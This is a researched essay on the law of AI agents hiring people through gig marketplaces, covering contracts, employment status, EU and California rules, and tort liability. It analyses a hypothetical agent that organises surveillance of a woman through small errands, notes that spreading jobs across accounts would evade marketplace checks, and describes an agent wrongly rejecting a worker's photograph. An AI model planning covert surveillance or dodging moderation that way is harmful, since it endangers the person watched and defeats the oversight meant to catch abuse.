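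This is an impressive score, but the test was too easy. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the listings, then tested them on the same listings. The rules also influenced the labels, because they flagged two listings that one coder had considered borderline, and the researchers looked again and added both to the harmful group. They report that the rules missed no harmful listings, as one would expect from rules fitted to known answers. They also did not count obvious tests and spam as false alarms. A fair test would use new listings that the researchers had not seen when they wrote the rules.

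YeckehZaare's results suggest that keyword rules could do poorly in such a test. He also wrote rules for RentAHuman listings, but his were meant to identify the kinds of proof that jobs required. They caught only 10.4% of the listings that human readers judged to require proof of identity. They also flagged 169 listings as requiring proof of location, but the readers disagreed on 120 of them. Listings for harmful jobs may contain more distinctive words than requests for proof do, but the people who post them have a reason to change the wording once they know about the rules.

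The address checks would probably pass all seven. Each listing offers $25 to one person, keeps the conversation on the site and mentions no accounts or passwords. The jobs that follow the woman would pass for the same reasons. A marketplace would be more likely to notice them if it compared all the jobs from one account, because hiring several strangers to report on the same person is suspicious even when each job alone is not. This comparison would fail if the agent spread the jobs across several accounts.

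Simple rules could still stop crude abuse, of which there was plenty in February. A listing for up to 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up for its full duration. Mehta and Deshkumar concluded that moderation appeared to be absent, but their data does not quite prove this. The site's public interface left out hidden and deleted listings, so the study would have missed any harmful jobs that RentAHuman removed.

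Wilkins reports in *Man Letting AI Rent Human Bodies Says Elon Musk Is His Hero* that RentAHuman introduced a verification badge for $10 a month, modelled on the one sold by the social network X. This is the company's known response to scams. Liteplo, the cofounder, argued that scamming stops being profitable when scammers have to pay. The fee may deter someone who needs hundreds of accounts, but it would do little to deter a poster who needs only one. A badge that anyone can buy also doesn't show whether a particular job is safe.

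RentAHuman could block people automatically. The JURIST commentator tried to register from Iran and learned during sign-up that jobs were not available in his country. In early December 2026, RentAHuman's home page advised customers to check a worker's profile verification, but it did not mention any screening of jobs. The company may screen jobs without saying so there. Y Combinator lists a team of three, so most of the screening would have to be automated.

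YeckehZaare's study came three months after the first count and covered more than three times as many listings, but it did not measure how many were harmful. It is therefore unclear whether the share of harmful listings has gone up or down since the site's first two weeks.

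## Who owes the worker their pay?

When an AI agent hires someone and the pay does not arrive, the deployer normally owes the money. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that current law treats an AI system as property, with no rights or duties, so the agent cannot owe the money or be sued for it. The JURIST commentator names three parties the worker's contract might be with: the developer, the company that owns the account, and the marketplace. The account owner, usually the deployer, is the most natural choice because it wanted the work done and supplied the money. The developer is more like a phone maker whose customer uses the phone to order a meal.

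Mukherjee and Chang compare the problem with slavery in Roman law. An enslaved person had no legal personality but could trade using a fund the master had set aside. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but his liability for other deals made in managing the fund was limited to its value. An AI agent's budget works a little like that fund. In the address-check case, 400 errands at $25 would cost $10,000, and under the Roman rule a worker hired after the money ran out might have recovered nothing. Modern contract law has no such automatic cap. If a hire counts as the deployer's own act, the deployer owes the full price, however little is left in the budget.

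### Can software make a binding contract?

The US Congress addressed part of this question in 2000 with the E-SIGN Act, a law on electronic signatures. Under the act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it. The act defines an electronic agent as any program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers this definition broad enough to include modern AI agents.

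However, the rule applies only if the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", a phrase the Act does not define. Baker McKenzie reads it as leaving courts to decide when attribution is appropriate. The Act therefore establishes that a hire by software can be a valid contract, but not who is bound by it. The word "solely" also limits the rule, because a deployer can still raise ordinary objections, for example that the two sides never agreed on a price.

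According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law. Ohio's version, which appears in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, allows an electronic agent and an individual to form a contract, including when the individual takes steps they were free to refuse. This fits a worker who applies for a job and does the work after an agent accepts the application.

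Australian law deals even more directly with a deployer that never looked at the job. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes a section of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act which says that a contract between an automated system and a person is not invalid merely because no human reviewed each of the system's actions.

### When does an agent's promise bind the deployer?

The law of agency has long dealt with people who make contracts for others. Desai and Riedl explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) that a legal agent can bind a principal by acting with actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers the principal's instructions and whatever the legal agent reasonably understands them to imply. In one of their examples, a manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m. but does not name a courier. The assistant probably has implied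 authority to pay FedEx $150, even though other services cost less.

Under apparent authority, a deal can bind a principal that had privately forbidden it if the principal's words or conduct led someone to reasonably believe it had authorised the deal. Desai and Riedl point out that without protection for outsiders, principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest. A deployer whose agent hires people to take photographs could likewise keep the useful ones and disown the hires that produced blurred ones.

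It is uncertain whether these rules apply to software. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential but non-binding summary of US law, states that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by Noam Kolt, calls this the apparent consensus but cites scholars who disagree. One of them argues that if a principal uses a computer as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Kolt also describes a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous.

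If software cannot be a legal agent, a court can treat it as a tool and the hire as the deployer's own act, much as if the deployer had filled in a web form. This would usually be better for the worker, because a principal can sometimes escape a contract by showing that its legal agent exceeded its authority, while a deployer would find it harder to disown an offer made by its own software. Under the compromise, deployers that gave their software more freedom might therefore find it easier to argue that a particular hire was unauthorised.

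In the address-check case, the firm could argue that asking the agent to check addresses did not imply permission to have strangers note when the woman left home. The workers would also have difficulty establishing apparent authority, because they had never heard of the firm. They could reply that the firm had connected the agent to the marketplace and paid for its jobs. If a court treated the agent as a tool, the workers would have a simpler claim. They may already have received their pay from escrow, in which case the argument would arise only if the firm wanted its money back.

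Agency law has another protection that works badly with software. If a human agent does not reveal who the principal is, or that one exists, the agent becomes a party to the contract too. This gives the outsider a known person to sue and the agent a good reason to name the principal. An AI agent that hides its deployer has no money of its own and faces no lawsuit. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) calls this the disclosure problem and suggests that developers make disclosure part of training agents to behave honestly.

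### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A well-known Canadian tribunal ruling dealt with a company that tried to distance itself from its software. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The policy on another page of the site did not allow the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused a refund.

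In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, when it was just part of the airline's website.

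The ruling is of limited use to an unpaid worker because Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract. Negligent misrepresentation means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and lose money by. Moffatt therefore had to show that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. A worker with a contract does not need to show this, since even a careful deployer owes the agreed price. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but did not give the tribunal a copy of them.

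No one doubted which company ran the website, either. The decision helps a worker who knows which company deployed the software but is told that the software acted on its own. California has since passed a law against a similar excuse. According to Baker McKenzie, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

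### What if nobody can find the deployer?

*Law at the Speed of AI* uses the term "orphan" for an AI agent with no identifiable legal person behind it. The deployer may have died, dissolved, made itself anonymous or never existed as a legal person. An anonymous deployer still owes the worker, who can claim the money after learning the deployer's name. If the deployer was a company that has since dissolved, nobody may be left to pay the worker.

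Deployers that leave no trace are probably a minority on RentAHuman. The JURIST commentator found ordinary cards and bank transfers on the payment page, although HRD described a marketplace that paid in cryptocurrency. Only 13 of the 303 listings in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample gave prices in cryptocurrency. A card payment normally leaves a record of the payer, although a criminal may use somebody else's card. The marketplace or its payment company may therefore have a name that the worker cannot see.

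Even if a worker knows whom to sue, suing over one errand rarely makes sense. Moffatt paid C$125 in tribunal fees, which Air Canada had to reimburse. A worker owed $25 would have to pay such fees first, possibly to pursue a deployer in another country. Escrow helps because a company that the worker can identify already holds the money.

Some unpaid people may have no contract to enforce. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for a job on RentAHuman before anyone had accepted the application. Mehta and Deshkumar describe this as work done before any duty to pay arises. That description may concede too much to the poster. Someone who publicly offers a reward for a lost dog generally owes it to the person who brings the dog back, and a "bounty" with a fixed price can look like the same kind of promise. The poster could answer that the site's procedure requires the poster to choose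 a worker first, and this is probably the better argument when a job has limited places.

Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to stop posters from closing a job without either paying or formally rejecting the applicants. This would give applicants a refusal they could challenge, though it would not guarantee payment.

### Employee, contractor or worker?

Someone who completes a job under a contract is entitled to the agreed price whatever their employment status. Status determines what else they can claim. An independent contractor has few other protections, while an employee may also be entitled to a minimum wage, paid leave and protection against unfair dismissal. UK law has a middle category, called "worker", for people who do the work themselves and are not running a business with the hirer as their customer. They are entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday, but usually cannot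 claim unfair dismissal.

The minimum wage could matter even for an errand. If a $25 address check takes three hours including travel, the worker earns about $8.33 an hour, which is below the legal minimum in many US states. A court would still have to decide whether the travel counted as working time.

Courts look at how people work in practice as well as at the label in their contract. Under France's particularly clear test, an employer has the power to give orders, check that the worker carries them out, and punish failures. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, applied this test when it ruled for an Uber driver in *Arrêt n°374 du 4 mars 2020 (19-13.316)* (2020). Dutch courts weigh all the circumstances, including whether the person takes genuine business risks.

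An AI agent can do everything in the French test. It writes the instructions, checks the photograph and can withhold approval for the pay. Software may also be capable of exercising an employer's authority. Eurofound's *Amsterdam court rules in favour of employee status Uber* (2021), a summary by an EU research agency, reports that a Dutch court called Uber's algorithmic management a "modern relationship of authority". An appeal court later overturned that ruling, but the reasons given in Eurofound's summary concern the drivers' independence, not the use of software.

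### What did the Uber rulings decide?

Three Uber cases reached different results, but they contradict each other less than the JURIST commentator suggests when he uses them to show that courts disagree about gig work. In *Uber BV v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court ruled that drivers were "workers" under UK law. He attributes the ruling largely to Uber's tight control over drivers' routes, fares and access to the app.

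He then writes that France's top court reversed its position in July 2025 after Uber "tweaked its app". Its rulings did change. CMS's *Uber n'est pas un employeur*, a law firm's note, contrasts two rulings for Uber on 9 July with earlier ones against it, the latest from March 2025. But according to Eurofound's *France highest court rules that Uber drivers are independent contractors* (2025), the court applied the same legal test as before, and the way drivers worked had changed.

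Ranc (2025), in *Uber (enfin) sous le seuil de la subordination*, sets out the facts behind the result. Drivers could choose their own routes, work for competitors and build up their own clientele. The app disconnected them after three refusals, but they could reconnect almost immediately. Uber had made some of the changes to comply with a 2019 French law, which stopped platforms from dropping drivers for refusing trips and required platforms to show drivers the distance and guaranteed minimum price in advance. Ranc expects other platforms to adapt in the same way. An EU presumption of employment, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026, may make that harder.

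The Dutch ruling was narrower than the commentary implies. On 27 January 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the 2021 decision that classified all Uber drivers as employees. Insurance Journal's *Dutch Court Rules Uber Drivers Can Be Treated as Self-Employed* (2026) reports that the court ruled that six drivers who joined Uber's appeal were self-employed. They had invested in their own vehicles, chose their hours and could reject rides. But Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) notes that other Uber drivers could still qualify as employees if their circumstances differed. GGI, an alliance of professional firms, explains that under Dutch law two drivers doing the same work may have different employment statuses.

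The courts also answered different questions. The UK court placed drivers in the middle category of "worker", whereas the French and Dutch courts decided whether they were employees. The same driver could qualify as a UK worker and still fail the French test.

### Do exact instructions make someone an employee?

The JURIST commentator argues that hiring through an AI agent strengthens the case that the worker is an employee. He reasons that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a job, the less room the worker has for judgement, and that a machine cannot make exceptions. But current agents can make exceptions. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, went months without applying its own rules on lateness.

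His main point is more persuasive, but customers can give exact instructions too. Someone who orders a wedding cake may specify every layer without becoming the baker's employer. Most errands are like that order. The worker must take a legible photograph of a name beside a door, but can decide whether to apply and how to get there. The French and Dutch courts gave weight to similar freedoms when they ruled for Uber.

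In other ways, someone doing errands looks less independent than the Dutch drivers, who had invested in cars and took financial risks. An address checker needs little more than a phone, does not set the price of a listed job, and can hardly build a clientele if the listings hide who the clients are. A court looking for signs of a genuine business might find very few. That still would not make the firm an employer, especially if the worker's only relationship with it lasted one afternoon.

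A short job can be employment, as when a restaurant hires a waiter for one evening. But the restaurant directs the waiter throughout the shift, while a worker hired to check an address mostly has to deliver a result. If an AI agent tracked that worker's location and kept sending new instructions, the job would look more like the waiter's.

Repeated work also strengthens the case. Suppose one person does 60 of the 400 address checks in a month, follows the same script each time, and gets fewer jobs after each rejected photograph. That person would earn up to $1,500 from one firm whose software gives orders, checks the work and punishes failures. They would also have more reason to obey than a one-off worker, because ignoring an instruction could cost them future income as well as $25.

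### Who would the employer be?

Even a worker with a good claim to employment needs to show who the employer is. On an agent marketplace, the powers that courts look for are split between two companies. At Andon Market, the employer is clearly Andon Labs:

| Feature | Deployer on RentAHuman | RentAHuman itself | Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Sets it, often through the agent | Takes a cut and often holds the money | Guarantees it |
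| Instructions | Gives them through the agent | Leaves them to the poster | Gives them mostly through Luna |
| Checking the work | Does so through the agent | Reviews disputes | Uses Luna, with some human review |
| Punishment | Can refuse to approve payment | Can exclude people from the site | Can dismiss staff |
| Relationship | Often a single job | Lasts as long as the worker's account | Has lasted months |

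The deployer is the better candidate for employer if it keeps giving work to the same person, because its agent directs what that person does. For a single errand, it looks more like a customer. The marketplace may deal with the worker for much longer, but it does not usually decide the work or the pay, which is an important difference from Uber. RentAHuman would be more like Uber if it began to set prices or ration jobs according to workers' past performance.

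Andon Labs avoided this problem by naming itself as the employer in the workers' contracts. A company is still bound by its employment contracts when software, rather than a human manager, recruits and supervises the workers. A deployer hiring through a marketplace could also name itself as the employer, but it would then take on an employer's obligations for jobs that may last only an hour.

### The unpaid address check

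The worker whose clear photograph the agent rejected has a good claim against the debt-collection firm. The firm told the agent to check addresses and gave it the money and access to hire people. Hiring this worker was well within those instructions, so the firm should owe the $25 whether a court treats the agent as a tool or compares it with a legal agent. It doesn't matter that nobody at the firm read the listing. The firm can't use the agent's mistake as a defence either, because the worker did what the contract required. If payment depended on the firm's approval, a court would probably expect the firm to judge the photograph honestly and reasonably.

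Handling the payment does not by itself make the marketplace the buyer. But if the marketplace holds the $25, it has to follow its own terms on when to release the money, and asking it to review the photograph is probably the worker's cheapest remedy. If the firm has an enterprise account, there is no money in escrow, so the worker has to pursue the firm for payment.

The worker would probably not count as the firm's employee after a single visit, but does not need to be an employee to claim the $25. The more immediate problem is that the listing never mentioned the firm, so the worker would first have to ask the marketplace who posted the job.

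## What do rules on management by algorithm require?

Contract law can get the unpaid address checker $25, but it does not make the debt-collection firm explain why its software rejected a clear photograph. The strictest rules on algorithmic management require companies to tell workers when software manages them, give reasons for its decisions, and have a human decide on dismissals. But legislators wrote these rules mainly for companies like Uber, and they fit poorly when a customer's AI agent gives the orders.

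### What researchers found before AI agents

For an influential 2016 study of Uber's drivers, Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark spent nine months reading drivers' online forums and interviewing them. They found that Uber knew far more about the work than the drivers did. Drivers had to accept a ride before seeing where the passenger was going. Passengers did much of a supervisor's job by rating drivers, because drivers with a low average could lose access to the app.

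Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin reviewed the wider research in 2020 and concluded that employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting and recommending what they do, to evaluate them by recording and rating their work, and to discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others. In *Ghost Work* (2019), Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri described people in the United States and India who did small online tasks, such as labelling images. These workers spent unpaid time looking for tasks, and some lost pay or their accounts and had nobody to ask why.

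Much of this also applies to AI agents. The information gap may be even wider, because someone hired by an agent may never learn what a job was for, while an Uber driver at least finds out where the passenger is going. Unpaid searching for work is probably common on RentAHuman too, since applications there far outnumbered hires.

But Uber's drivers all worked under one company's software, so they could compare experiences and work out some of its rules. Each deployer can give its agent different instructions, and a general-purpose agent can write new ones for every job. Workers would find it harder to spot a pattern, and a regulator would have to inspect thousands of deployers' arrangements instead of one company's system. Workers can at least ask an agent questions in ordinary language, though the answer may be unreliable because a language model can give a plausible reason that had little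 to do with its decision.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about such software, according to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026). The OECD's 2025 report on the survey found that managers often thought the tools improved their decisions. Their complaints included unclear accountability and tools whose reasoning they could not follow. The survey measured managers' opinions, so it is weak evidence of how the software affected their workers.

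### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The most detailed law on the subject is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It covers work done in the EU through a "digital labour platform", wherever the platform is based. A directive sets out what member states' own laws must achieve, and states had until 2 December 2026 to pass those laws.

The directive makes it easier for workers to show that they are employees. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone, a court must presume that the platform employs them. The platform then has to prove otherwise, which matters because the platform knows how its software works and the worker usually does not. National law still determines what counts as employment, so French courts can keep the test they applied to Uber's drivers. The presumption applies only to work from 2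 December 2026 onwards, and states need not use it in tax, criminal or social security cases.

Most of the rules on software also protect self-employed people. A platform must tell workers, by their first working day, which automated systems monitor them or help make decisions about them, what data those systems use, and the grounds for refusing payment or closing an account. Before selection begins, it must tell applicants about the systems used to select people. Platforms may not use these systems to process data about workers' emotional states or private conversations.

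Workers can also ask for an explanation of any decision that software took or supported, and discuss it with a human contact. If the platform refuses payment or suspends an account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. These rights do not cover self-employed people who count as "business users" under another EU law, broadly those who sell to consumers. The address checker was working for a firm, so that exception would probably not apply.

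Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account, or to do something equally harmful to the worker. Refusing one $25 payment is probably not serious enough for this rule to apply, but the address checker would still be entitled to written reasons and a review.

Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years. The people who oversee the software need the training and authority to override it, and platforms may not punish them for doing so. Fines for breaching the data-protection rules on automated management can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

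A less prominent rule requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact each other. In the address-check case, the people watching the woman might have used it to discover that they were all reporting on the same person, although one of them would first have had to become suspicious and ask.

### How many countries met the deadline?

Only four of the 27 member states (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) passed the laws the directive requires in time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in a Hungarian news report (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans.

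The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) counted only three in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, and Lithuania was not among them. According to them, about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. France, where Uber won its 2025 rulings, was still drafting its law.

Unions fear that some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protections, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The directive forbids states from using it as a reason to lower protection.

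Because of the delay, workers in most of the EU cannot yet rely on the full set of rights. A worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot create a whole system of notices and reviews.

### Does the directive cover an agent marketplace?

The directive gives its duties to platforms, so much depends on what counts as one. A digital labour platform is a person or company whose service meets four conditions:

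- It operates at least partly at a distance by electronic means, such as a website.
- It responds to a request from a recipient of the service.
- Organising paid work by individuals is a necessary and essential part of it.
- It involves the use of automated monitoring or decision-making systems.

The debt-collection firm probably does not qualify as a platform, because it requests the address checks and is therefore the recipient of the service. The European Union recognises in the directive's preamble that a platform may sometimes be the recipient of its own service. A deployer that built a site to recruit people for its own errands might therefore count as a platform, but this firm used someone else's marketplace.

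A lawyer could argue instead that the firm is an "intermediary", though a court would more likely see it as an ordinary customer. The directive defines one type of intermediary as a business that has contracts with both the platform and the worker, for the purpose of making platform work available. Read literally, this could describe a firm that posts jobs on RentAHuman, but the preamble refers to businesses that people work through, such as subcontractors. If the firm did count as an intermediary, states would have to give its workers the same level of protection, where appropriate by making the firm and the marketplace jointly liable.

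Companies were dividing up an employer's functions long before AI agents could hire anyone. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) discusses subcontracting in German food delivery. It supports a suggestion from the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states in federal legislation, that platforms should have to employ their workers directly. That would prevent a delivery company from putting a subcontractor between itself and its couriers. The requirement would be harder to apply to a marketplace whose customers change with every job.

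RentAHuman is more likely than the firm to count as a platform. It connects people with paid jobs, often holds the money and decides disputes. According to the preamble, though, organising work requires at least a significant role in matching supply and demand, and sites that only advertise offers or requests do not count. RentAHuman could argue that posters and their agents do the matching.

RentAHuman could also point out that the software choosing workers and checking photographs belongs to the deployer. But the wording of the definition favours workers here, because it requires only that the service involve "the use of" automated systems, without specifying whose. A marketplace built so that customers' agents can select workers arguably meets that condition. RentAHuman also has automation of its own, such as automatically releasing pay when the hiring side does nothing.

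If a court accepted this argument, the marketplace would have to explain decisions that its customers' software had made. RentAHuman might know that an agent had rejected the photograph but not why. It could solve this by requiring deployers to submit reasons and letting its own staff overrule them. If the court rejected the argument, nobody would owe the worker an explanation under the directive.

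Even if the directive applied, the presumption of employment would be less useful because it concerns the worker's contract with the marketplace, while the detailed orders come from the deployer. The person who did 60 address checks for one firm might have a good claim to be that firm's employee, but would have to prove it without the presumption.

EU data-protection law partly fills the gap because it covers any organisation that decides how to use personal data, including a deployer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, someone subject to a seriously harmful decision based solely on automated processing can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Losing a job would normally be serious enough to qualify, but losing $25 might not be.

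### The EU's AI Act and the ILO's convention

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, suits hiring by AI agents better because it gives deployers duties of their own. It defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. It generally treats AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to recruit or select people, make decisions about promotion or dismissal, or monitor performance. The category also covers "access to self-employment", so calling the worker a contractor would not necessarily exempt a deployer.

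As adopted, the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to have competent people oversee them and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Deployers must also tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. These duties address two problems on RentAHuman, where workers could not reliably tell whether software was hiring them and had no right to see its records. Logs could show what an agent had received and how it responded, though not always why it rejected a photograph.

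General-purpose agents complicate this because a system's classification depends partly on the purpose its provider intended, and a developer may sell an agent for general office work without mentioning recruitment. A customer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a customer's usual ones and include risk management and technical documentation. Lawyers could argue about whether telling a general-purpose agent to find someone for an errand changes its purpose. If it does, a small firm could acquire obligations that only a software company is equipped to meet.

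The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them. For employment systems, they would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, has worked on global rules for platform work. In June 2025 its annual conference decided that the rules would consist of a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the second round of negotiations for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so workers would also depend on their own governments to act.

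### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California tried twice to regulate automated management. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), known as SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers in advance which automated systems would be used to make decisions about them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to businesses using innocuous tools, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post about the later law.

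On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a human corroborate the result, and may not use a result it cannot corroborate. The employer must then tell the employee in writing that software was the main basis for the decision, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the software used.

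*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that no other US state had banned relying solely on software for these decisions. California's main union federation sponsored the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

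Late amendments made the law much less useful for people who do errands. An earlier version protected independent contractors as well as employees, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators later replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed most references to deactivation (shutting someone out of an app). California presumes that workers are employees unless the hirer proves otherwise, so some people on marketplaces might still qualify. But the law does not cover hiring or a refusal to pay for a single job.

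Legislators also removed workers' right to sue under the act, and the final text leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. GovBuddy's summary wrongly says that workers can bring their own cases. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which may matter to a firm that wrongly dismisses hundreds of people but is unlikely to worry one that dismisses a single employee. One provision does favour workers. Once the authorities show that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the system.

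The definition of an employer is broad. It includes anyone who controls a person's wages, hours or working conditions "directly or indirectly, or through an agent". A company could hardly avoid it by having an AI agent give the orders. The rules would apply differently to some of the hires described so far:

| Hire | Platform Work Directive | AI Act's employment rules | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
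| An errand in an EU country, posted on RentAHuman by a firm's agent | May cover RentAHuman; probably not the firm | Could cover the firm | Does not apply |
| A barista hired by Mona at the Stockholm café | Does not apply, because a café with its own staff is not a platform | Could cover Andon Labs | Does not apply |
| A shop worker managed by Luna in San Francisco | Does not apply | Does not apply | Covers discipline and dismissal from July 2027 |

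### Can a worker sue the company that made the software?

The rules so far mostly concern the company that uses the software. *Mobley v. Workday*, an American discrimination case, tests whether its supplier can be liable too. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes human-resources software, in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

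Workday was not the employer for any of those jobs. But in July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' legal agent, because they had handed it the traditional task of rejecting applicants. This argument avoids the question of whether software can be a legal agent, because the alleged agent is Workday, a company that can appear in court and pay damages.

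Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law. Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it could expose the California-based company to the laws of all 50 states and many countries. The case is still at an early stage on liability, and none of these rulings establishes that Workday discriminated against anyone.

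Mobley's argument would be harder to use against the developer of a general-purpose AI agent. Employers bought Workday's product to handle job applications. The debt-collection firm bought an agent that could do many kinds of work, and its developer may not have known that it would recruit people. A developer that advertised its agent as a recruiter would be closer to Workday's position. Most American employment discrimination laws protect employees and job applicants, so someone rejected for a one-off errand might have to rely on other laws.

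### What is human review worth?

Human review does little good if the reviewer simply agrees with the machine. According to SmarterArticles, a lawyer for Amazon wrote in 2018 that the company's warehouse system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it fired people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. Between August 2017 and September 2018, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at one Baltimore warehouse, which had about 2,500 full-time staff. Those figures do not show how many warnings supervisors examined or overrode, so it is unclear from them whether the safeguard worked.

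Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, called this kind of rubber-stamping "quasi-automation" in 2019. He warned that companies could use it to escape rules written for fully automated decisions. EU data-protection law is vulnerable because its right to human intervention applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. SB 947 covers decisions based solely or primarily on software. The Platform Work Directive goes further and grants rights to an explanation and review even when software only supported a decision.

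The evidence a reviewer sees can matter as much as the reviewer's authority. SB 947 allows a human to corroborate a decision using the same data that the software used. If that data is wrong, the reviewer may confirm the error. In the address-check case, a reviewer who read only the agent's report that the name was illegible would probably agree with the rejection, but one who opened the photograph would see the mistake in seconds. One employee could check all 400 photographs in a working day at a minute each, so the firm could not easily claim that checking was impractical.

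A reviewer's attention is harder to guarantee than training or authority. SmarterArticles cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that people become complacent about automation when they handle several tasks at once. A manager who approves an agent's decisions between other duties is in that position. The directive's requirements for training and authority would help a reviewer who noticed a mistake, but they do not ensure time to notice it.

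The people who reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee had also nudged Luna towards it, so their approval was a weak independent check. If SB 947 had been in force, Andon Labs could probably have met the corroboration requirement by checking the attendance records. It would also have had to tell the employee if it had relied primarily on Luna, and provide a human contact.

Companies could measure whether their reviewers are paying attention. If reviewers rarely overrule the software, the software may be good or the reviewers may be approving everything. Mixing in some recommendations known to be wrong, and stopping them before they affect anyone, would help distinguish the two.

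## Who pays when someone is hurt?

In the address-check case, the woman whom strangers watched has a better claim against the debt-collection firm than the worker who broke an ankle. The firm's own software planned the surveillance, whereas the law usually expects independent contractors, such as this worker, to look after their own safety. Both would sue in tort, the part of civil law that compensates people for wrongs other than broken contracts.

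Most accident claims are for negligence, which roughly means carelessness. The victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their harm, as Herbosch explains in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025). American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

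B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If one in 10,000 visits to a stranger's door ends in an injury costing $20,000, the expected loss is $2 per visit, or $800 for all 400 addresses. A line telling workers to turn back if a path looks unsafe costs almost nothing, so a careful firm would include it. Sending an inspector to every house first would cost far more than $800, so the firm doesn't need to do that.

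Vicarious liability is one party's liability for a wrong done by another. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, such as careless driving.

### Is a hirer responsible for a contractor?

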